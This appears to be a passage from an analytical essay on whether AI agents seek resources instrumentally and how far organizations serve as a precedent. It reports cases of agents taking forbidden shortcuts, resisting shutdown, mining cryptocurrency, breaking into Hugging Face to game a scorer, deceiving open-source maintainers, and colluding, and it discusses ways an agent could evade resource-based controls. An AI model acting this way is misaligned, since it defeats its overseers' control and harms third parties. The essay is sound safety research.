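*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied whether a shortcut was useful and whether the rules allowed it. In one of its seven tasks, an agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can cut costs and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts included using a more privileged account to get computing time and interfering with shutdown controls.

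Ten models did each task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in 86 (5.1 percent). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for none. The table gives the number for each version, some calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
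|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential language as well | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence in any of these tests that agents take things because they help with the task. The rules allowed the shortcut in both versions, and agents almost always left it alone when it didn't help. If they had been taking resources out of habit, or acting out a story about greedy machines, they should have used the shortcut more often when it was useless. However, the numbers are small. The 18 cases in these two versions also broke no rule, so the headline rate of 5.1 percent includes some behavior that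 wasn't disobedient.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, but it also changes what the task needs, because the shortcut becomes the only way to finish. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred exactly that amount from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it, and left the task unfinished. Agents didn't take the shortcut in most of these runs, although some might have used it if they had found it.

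Unclear instructions explain some of the cases, as the count rose from 4 to 14 when the rule was vague. But in 69 of the 83 cases reviewed, agents had opened the relevant policy, or another document stating the limit, before acting. They had also usually tried the official route first.

A small follow-up with the Gemini models repeated the version with the blocked route, and they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The number fell to 4 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy, when they put the limit in the prompt, and when they gave the agents an approved way to report that they were stuck. Being able to report didn't make the other team's money less useful, so some of the earlier behaviour probably came from having no acceptable way to stop. Training that mostly rewarded finished tasks might produce this behaviour, but the results can't show whether it did.

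### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

In 2025 researchers disagreed about a similar problem involving shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and told them the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could continue.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and traced the model's resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal, rather than to a desire to survive. The resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority.

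Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. The strongest version in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* required the model to allow itself to be shut down and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced resistance but did not end it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent under stricter prompting. So ambiguous instructions seem to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior, but not that of every model.

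Palisade's later article, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. The instruction's location shouldn't affect an agent that is calculating how to finish its task, so the difference may reflect a quirk of training.

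One reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* replied that the explanation missed the interesting question in the experiments, whether models reason their way to unwanted behaviour because it helps with a goal. An agent might resist shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, or because training has made it generally tend to stay switched on. DeepMind's result counts against a general tendency in Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fits instrumental reasoning about the present task very well, because resistance no longer served the goal once allowing shutdown became more important than finishing the maths.

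Models in other tests also schemed more when the prompt stressed their goals. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding an explicit long-term goal raised the scheming rate to between 74 and 81 percent in four models. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which scheming fell to almost nothing without language stressing the goal. Businesses almost never use such language in their prompts, according to the researchers, so tests that include it may greatly overstate how often scheming occurs in ordinary use.

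But in another experiment that Fortune describes, Gemini 3 Flash disabled a different model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials, even though the prompts did not stress any goal. The two models had a history of friendly interaction. Protecting the other model has no obvious use for the agent's own task, so instrumental convergence explains this behavior poorly. Imitation of human loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation.

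### Cryptocurrency during training

The clearest reported case of an agent taking resources comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers on which ROME was training. The developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the suspicious traffic recurred over several runs, at times when ROME was using tools and running code.

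The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. The developers found that the prompts contained no instructions to do either, and that the tasks required neither. They called these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting the agent use tools during reinforcement learning.

The mining clearly went beyond the task, but calling it "instrumental" is harder to justify. An agent that wanted money as a means would need something to spend it on, and the report's account of the incident doesn't identify anything. Imitation is a reasonable alternative explanation, because criminals often hijack cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency and there is a lot of text about how they do it. Training may also have accidentally rewarded mining when the agent completed its assigned task in the same run. Researchers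 would need to see the agent's reasoning during those episodes and know how often it mined to choose between these explanations.

### Breaking into a company to understand a scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and why. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

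According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined an attack that gained access to another company's systems. METR concluded that they did this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

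The agents therefore sought access as a means to a better score, which is much closer to instrumental convergence than the mining was. The intended task didn't require breaking into Hugging Face, but cheating the scorer may have required information that the agents were looking for there. Training could also have taught them to pursue scores in this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to check whether particular training runs reinforced this misbehaviour.

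The 700 participating agents were reading each other's messages, so they did not decide to attack independently, and the evidence is weaker than their number makes it look. The evidence about motives is also less reliable because 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

### Out-of-scope actions in British tests

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents tried to break into a simulated computer network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations.

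| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to help itself solve the exercise by deceiving the maintainers of a real open-source project to gain influence over it. A maintainer rejected the malicious code the agent submitted, and AISI found no resulting harm.

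AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within its limits. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

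The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This doesn't show that the first agent was building up a reserve of resources for its own future use.

AISI has also counted how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, and that every model cheated at least sometimes.

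How often a model exceeds its limits varies greatly with the test, so a score of zero on one test doesn't mean it will stay within them everywhere. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions or use excessive access. But Socket reports that in independent tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities.

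### Has anyone changed only the goal?

The most direct way to test instrumental convergence is to give the same model different goals in an otherwise identical environment and check whether it seeks the same resources. None of the experiments above did this. *SchemeArena* compared agents with and without an explicit goal. Azarm and colleagues varied threats and oversight, and Alparslan and colleagues varied the stage of training.

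*Instrumental Choices* included seven different objectives, but each came with its own files, rules and shortcut. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. Those objectives may have given agents more reason to take the shortcut, or their shortcuts may have been easier to find. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their results do not establish convergence across final goals.

A better experiment could give agents the same workspace, with spare computing credits, and ask some to train a model, some to answer customers' messages and some to tidy a folder. The researchers would first measure how many credits each job needed. They could also include a job that was already finished. If agents take credits only as a means of doing the job, they should take them for every job where credits help, roughly in proportion to the need, and take none otherwise.

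However, changing the prompt may not change the agent's final goal. Suppose training has produced an agent whose final goal is to have its work marked as complete. It would have that goal whether it was training a model or tidying a folder, so taking credits for both tasks would not show that different final goals lead to the same behaviour. To test this, researchers would have to train copies of one model towards different goals, confirm that the copies had learned them, and put all the copies in the same workspace.

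## How far does the comparison carry from organizations to AI agents?

No experiment has yet shown whether AI agents with different final goals seek the same resources, so people often use organizations as a precedent when predicting what more capable agents will do. Some argue that AI agents will expand because agencies and firms with very different purposes have done so. Others argue that society can probably keep AI agents in check because it has mostly kept companies in check, even though companies have pursued profit for centuries with far more money and staff than any individual.

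Both arguments assume that the causes of organizations' behaviour also apply to AI agents. Officials may enlarge their agencies to win promotion, and companies may behave well because their directors are afraid of prison. If those are the causes, organizations are a poor guide to how an AI agent will act, because nobody can promote or imprison it.

### An argument that proves too much

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that artificial agents already exist in the form of corporations. Corporations have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out, so they meet a standard textbook definition of an intelligent agent. He put charities, unions, churches and governments in the same category. He cited Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as evidence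 that a large company is a different agent from even its most powerful member.

The Apple example shows that no single person controlled the company, but not that the company had a goal of its own, since the managers who opposed Jobs may each have had private reasons. Kuipers accepted that one could call the episode office politics, but thought that office politics was also how a company makes decisions.

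In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace used corporations to test the usual argument that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. That argument has three steps. First, AI systems more capable than people will probably pursue goals. Second, those goals will probably be very bad for humans, partly because most goals give a reason to control everything. Third, such systems would be able to take control, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power.

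Grace rewrote the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Companies that pursue goals are useful, nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals humanity would want, and a large company can do things that no individual can. The argument then implies that corporations will soon take control of the future from humans. Hardly anyone believes this, although companies do plenty of harm. If the argument fails for corporations, it must be missing something.

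One could reply that companies consist of people, who can rein them in, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace allowed that this might be right, but said the argument about AI would then have to include these restraints and explain why AI systems lack them. She still considered an existential catastrophe from AI a reasonable worry, but couldn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely.

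### What companies are bad at

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* lists many of the differences that Grace's challenge calls for. A large group of people can design a much better airliner than any one engineer because they can divide the work, but strategy is harder to divide. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft couldn't have played Go much better than its best player. Garry Kasparov also won a chess game against "the World", a large group of people choosing moves together. The article suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually less astute than their cleverest employee.

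A company can't do much to improve the brains of its staff, but an AI system might not have this limit. It could run a single mind on more hardware, think faster than people and improve its own methods.

However, the article compares companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would kill anyone in its way and can make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Some of the differences it lists are therefore true by definition. The list does show that we could learn little about such a system from the history of companies, but not that anyone will build one.

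Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think a company has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It employs a small fraction of the world's people, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort coordinating with one another. AI systems, by contrast, could keep improving. Jenner and Treutlein claim that people will keep building more capable systems until one can take over, because people want difficult things, such as an end to all disease. They don't claim that a system slightly cleverer than a person could do it. Competition also makes easy goals difficult, since an AI system that places political advertisements well may be enough to win an election only until the other party has one too.

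This meets Grace's challenge, since it identifies something that AI systems may have and companies lack. But it depends on forecasting both how capable AI systems will become and how well people will be able to control them. People may get better at control as AI systems improve, partly by using other AI systems. Similarly, a modern soldier could defeat many medieval ones but couldn't conquer a modern country alone, because its defenders have modern weapons too.

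### Are governments a better precedent?

Another objection to Grace's comparison is that the most powerful organizations are governments, not companies. If the greatest danger from AI comes from the most powerful systems, the natural comparison is with the governments of the United States and China. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people and used it disastrously.

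Companies may also look fairly harmless only because governments, which are stronger, supervise them. No government would let a company keep nuclear missiles, and we don't know what companies would do if nobody could stop them.

The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union fits instrumental convergence quite well, since two governments with opposed official aims wanted the same weapons. But each also wanted them because the other had them. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, but the record of governments doesn't settle whether capable agents escape control. Survivorship bias also makes that record look more reassuring than it should, because nobody would be left to record a government that had ended civilization.

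Kuipers worried that although companies have to obey the law, they can spend money to influence the voters and politicians who make it. He compared the possible result for humans to the position of chickens and dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. He didn't think this was inevitable, and he considered the risk of a robot takeover very small. Still, his worry complicates the claim that society keeps companies in check. Greyhound's executives, for example, broke no rules when they shaped Arizona's takeover law.

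### Seven differences

The table gives a rough verdict on the main differences between organizations and AI agents.

| Feature | Organizations | AI agents | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' private aims | Staff want pay, rank or an easy life | A single agent has no staff | Removes one cause of growth, but also a restraint |
| Access to resources | Mostly grants, sales and loans | Grants, plus anything an agent's tools let it take | Makes AI agents harder to contain |
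| Sanctions | Can reach the people who decide | Reach the owner or developer more easily than the agent | Makes AI agents harder to contain |
| Speed and copying | Slow decisions; new staff need training | Fast decisions; a copy needs no training | Makes AI agents harder to contain |
| Unity of purpose | Factions and departments | Copies may cooperate or compete | Uncertain |
| Rivals of similar strength | Nearly always present | Depends on who builds what, and when | Decides how much the precedent is worth |
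| Completion of the goal | Staff often need new work | An agent may have no reason to continue | Makes expansion less likely, but threats less effective |

### Private aims can stop an organization

Much of the evidence on why organizations grow concerns how growth benefits their members. Chief executives earn more after an expansion, and a larger agency can give its head more patronage. An AI agent has no salary or career, so this evidence doesn't apply to it unless training has led it to want something similar.

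But members' aims also prevent organizations from doing terrible things. As Arbital remarks, even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to a plan that killed them along with everyone else. An executive may give up profits for fear of being sued. John Mumma, the regional forester, resisted demands for more logging because he cared about the forests. A director usually needs the help of many people like these to do anything drastic, whereas an AI agent that can do all the work itself does not.

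A single agent may also pass up power that would be useful and easy to get, because it cares about more than one thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for a catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish that this is likely.

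The history of organizations doesn't establish it either, since many agency heads ask for more money but hardly any try to overthrow the legislature that funds them.

Whether AI agents have scruples like Thorstad's depends partly on their training. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and the model refused for sensible reasons. The refusal shows that the model recognized the objection, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it has tools and a task to finish. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, could presumably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong.

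Thorstad also complains that many of the standard examples of AI goals going wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. The Hugging Face agents were far more capable, so the incident weakens this complaint. It does less to weaken his conclusion, because a break-in falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity.

Grace suggests that people may not want to build single-minded agents. She imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a better one also controls the windows, and the most extreme keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. Few customers would want the last one. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways, and buyers of AI agents may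 feel the same. If so, the market will favour agents that behave somewhat like a conscientious employee and ignore many opportunities to gain resources.

### Asking for resources and taking them

A government agency that wants more money usually has to ask for it. An agency head who tried to take it from the treasury would need accomplices, any of whom could expose the theft. AI agents also depend mostly on what people give them, but an agent with access to computers can sometimes take resources without asking, as the AI agent ROME did when it used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency.

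AI agents may also gain resources without seeking them, much as agencies do when legislators give them new work during a crisis. Someone who has to approve every purchase and password will get tired of it, and may end up giving the agent a company credit card. The agent's access could then grow for years even if it never asked for anything. An observer who looked only at how much access the agent had might think the agent had sought it, when the owner had granted it out of impatience.

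### What principal-agent theory can offer

Economists use principal-agent theory to study cases in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), who may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. Niskanen's sponsor and agency head are one example, and shareholders and managers are another. In each case, economists examine what the principal can observe, how hard it is to check the agent's work, and which rewards and penalties would change the agent's behaviour.

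Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use these questions in *How to Count AIs* to argue that holding an AI agent's owner responsible isn't enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage. The company can screen its staff and discipline bad managers, but it can't watch everyone all the time. The employee could prevent the murders simply by not committing them, so the law needs a way to influence the employee. Similarly, someone who checked every decision an AI agent made would lose most of the benefit of having one.

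A court can fine a company and also send its chief executive to prison. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would bear most of the risk but receive only part of the gain. No comparable penalty exists for an AI agent. Fining its owner may make the owner more careful, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to behave unless the agent cares about the owner's money.

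Finding the right agent to penalize may also be difficult. Kuipers noted that companies can split, merge and hide behind dummy companies in ways that people can't. AI agents could do this in seconds. Arbel and colleagues describe someone who lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other systems, one of which connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents involved no longer exist, and no one can tell which of them authorized the connection.

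The theory is less useful for predicting how badly things could go with AI agents. Its remedies for managers depend on knowing roughly what managers want, and nobody knows what AI agents want with similar confidence. The usual models also assume that the parties can't multiply and that somebody will enforce the contract, but an AI agent might copy itself or alter the records its owner uses to check its work.

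One encouraging result partly carries over to AI agents. In the example based on Miller and Moe's model, how the sponsor bought the agency's output mattered more than what the agency head wanted, so good procedures may limit an AI agent even when we don't know its aims. But the legislative committee in that model could set the rules and count what it was buying. Someone who gives an AI agent a job like diplomacy, where results are hard to measure, would have the same trouble overseeing it as Congress has with the State Department.

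### Will copies work together?

A company is not inherently faster than the people in it. Adding staff helps with divisible work, but someone still has to recruit them, train them and tell them what the others are doing. This slowness gives regulators time to react. An AI agent could act before anybody notices, and a copy of it starts with everything the original has learned.

Whether copies of an agent share a purpose depends on what the original wants. Arbel and colleagues contrast an agent that wants users to get help with an agent that wants to be the one who helps them. Copies of the first can pool their resources, but copies of the second would each try to get the resources first, like colleagues competing for the same promotion. Instructions can also divide copies. If one copy is told to book its user a flight to Istanbul and another is told to book the same user a flight to Copenhagen,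 each may see the other as an obstacle.

A large group of AI agents might develop departments and rivalries, which would make the literature on bureaucracy more relevant. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this won't reliably happen, since hundreds of agents joined the same attack. But those agents had the same test to pass, and agents with competing tasks might have behaved differently.

### Power in a crowded world

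Companies and agencies have rivals. A company that tries to expand has to deal with other companies, governments, customers and public opinion, all made up of people who think as fast and as well as its own managers. Arbital treats this as one of the main reasons companies behave as they do.

Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about AI. He thinks there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it often won't help us predict what an agent will do. Unless we know what the agent wants, we may be unable to say which of two options gives it more power. An agent content with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few terrible ones, while an agent that dislikes nearly everything mainly wants the ability to bring about the few outcomes it likes. The two could make opposite choices and both be seeking power in a reasonable sense.

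When a larger budget comes with more interference, agencies have to choose between more money and less interference. We can't predict from the convergence thesis alone which they will prefer.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that power would let it get almost anything it wants. The thesis predicts less in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and may mean giving up something attractive, such as a quiet life. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied seem to have chosen the quiet life.

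Grace similarly argues that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she does other things instead. Taking over might be easier for an AI system than for her, but it would have to be so much easier that this otherwise absurd plan became the best one available.

Nearly all the organizations that researchers have studied were in Tarsney's crowded world. The behaviour of these organizations is therefore some guide to AI agents that face equally capable rivals, but almost none to an agent with a large lead over everyone else. We can't find out which case we are in by counting AI agents, because a million copies with the same purpose aren't rivals.

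Some philosophers are more sceptical than Tarsney. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that seeking power is one of them. Tarsney thinks that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

### When the task is finished

The polio charity's staff had a reason to look for another disease when their work ran low. An AI agent that has finished resizing some photographs has no job to lose, so it may stop. On this point, the comparison with organizations probably makes AI agents look more expansionist than they are.

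A deadline also weakens the case for acquiring resources. Omohundro's chess robot could always play more chess, but Grace points out that a player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend that time acquiring resources to play better. Many tasks people give AI agents today are like the timed game. But an agent given the task of running a company or preventing all disease would have more in common with an agency whose mission never ends.

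A goal that an agent can finish is not always safer than an open-ended one. Suppose an agent could complete its task this afternoon by breaking a rule, and its owner would punish it tomorrow by taking away all its computing power. If the agent cares only about the task, the punishment won't deter it, because it will no longer need the computing power. An agency head who expects to need another grant next year has a much stronger reason to follow the rules.

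### Control through the computing budget

Arbel and colleagues try to use the convergence argument to human advantage, though writers on AI risk usually treat an agent's need for resources as a danger. An agent that needs resources has something to lose, so whoever controls those resources can influence what it does. An AI agent, for example, can't run without computing power. Arbel and colleagues call this the "resource constraint thesis".

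One proposal is a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run. The company would hold the money and computing power that the agents use, and each of its actions would need a digital certificate that outsiders could check against a public register. If the agents harmed someone, the victim could sue the company and a court could take its assets. This threat could deter even agents that don't respect the law or feel fear, as long as they recognize that they could achieve less with fewer resources.

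The agent in charge would also have a reason to share its authority carefully. If it gave full access to an agent with different aims, that agent could spend all the company's money on its own projects, and nobody would pay it back. Companies that shared access carelessly would run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like agents with fairly consistent goals, which would make their responses to fines easier to predict.

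This is close to a legislature's control over an agency. Congress could shrink the army after each war because the army had no other source of money. But legislators who badly want an agency's output rarely threaten its budget, and a firm that can't operate without its AI agents may be equally reluctant to cut them off.

The threat also becomes weaker if the agent can get resources elsewhere. Suppose an agent has 100 credits of computing power, and breaking a rule would bring it another 30, which it keeps even if caught. There is a 50 percent chance that its owner finds out and takes away the original 100. The expected loss is 50 credits, so an agent that wants as many credits as possible obeys the rule. If the agent could replace 60 of the lost credits from another supplier, it would lose only 40 when caught, and the expected loss would fall to 20. That is less than the 30 it would gain,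 so it would break the rule even though its owner's monitoring and punishment haven't changed.

Pfeffer and Salancik's account of dependence applies to AI agents too. An agent badly needs computing power. How easily it could get more from someone else depends on how many companies sell computing power, how carefully they check their customers, and how hard computing power is to steal.

Arbel and colleagues recognize much of this problem. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers because their business is illegal, and others would rather not ask who is buying. An agent might also lie about which company it belongs to. They therefore don't think a voluntary scheme would be enough. Under their proposal, AI agents doing anything economically important would have to act through a registered company, and businesses that dealt with them would have to check that they did, much as banks must check who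 their customers are. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm.

They also argue that these rules would discourage an agent from secretly copying itself to another computer. A copy that nobody runs is like "DNA in a test tube", and it would have trouble buying computing power without a registered company behind it. This is a good argument about agents that have to buy what they use, but it is much weaker for an agent that can take over other people's computers or find a person willing to run it.

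Controlling an agent through its resources may give it a new reason to look for a second supplier, just as a manufacturer that depends on one bank has a reason to find another. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent with a legal way to earn money has less need to acquire it secretly, and that courts can reach money held openly. That seems right while the agent is small. But an agent could behave well for years, build up a large legal reserve, and then misbehave once it no longer depended on anyone's approval. The firms that won lawsuits show a mild form of this independence, since their managers could buy oil wells without first persuading investors to pay for them.

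Owners could limit the reserve by giving the agent computing power in small amounts and taking back what it doesn't use. Government agencies under a similar rule rush to spend everything before the year ends, so an AI agent might do the same. Researchers could test this by giving agents more computing credits than a task needs, changing only whether unused credits expire, and counting how many the agents spend.
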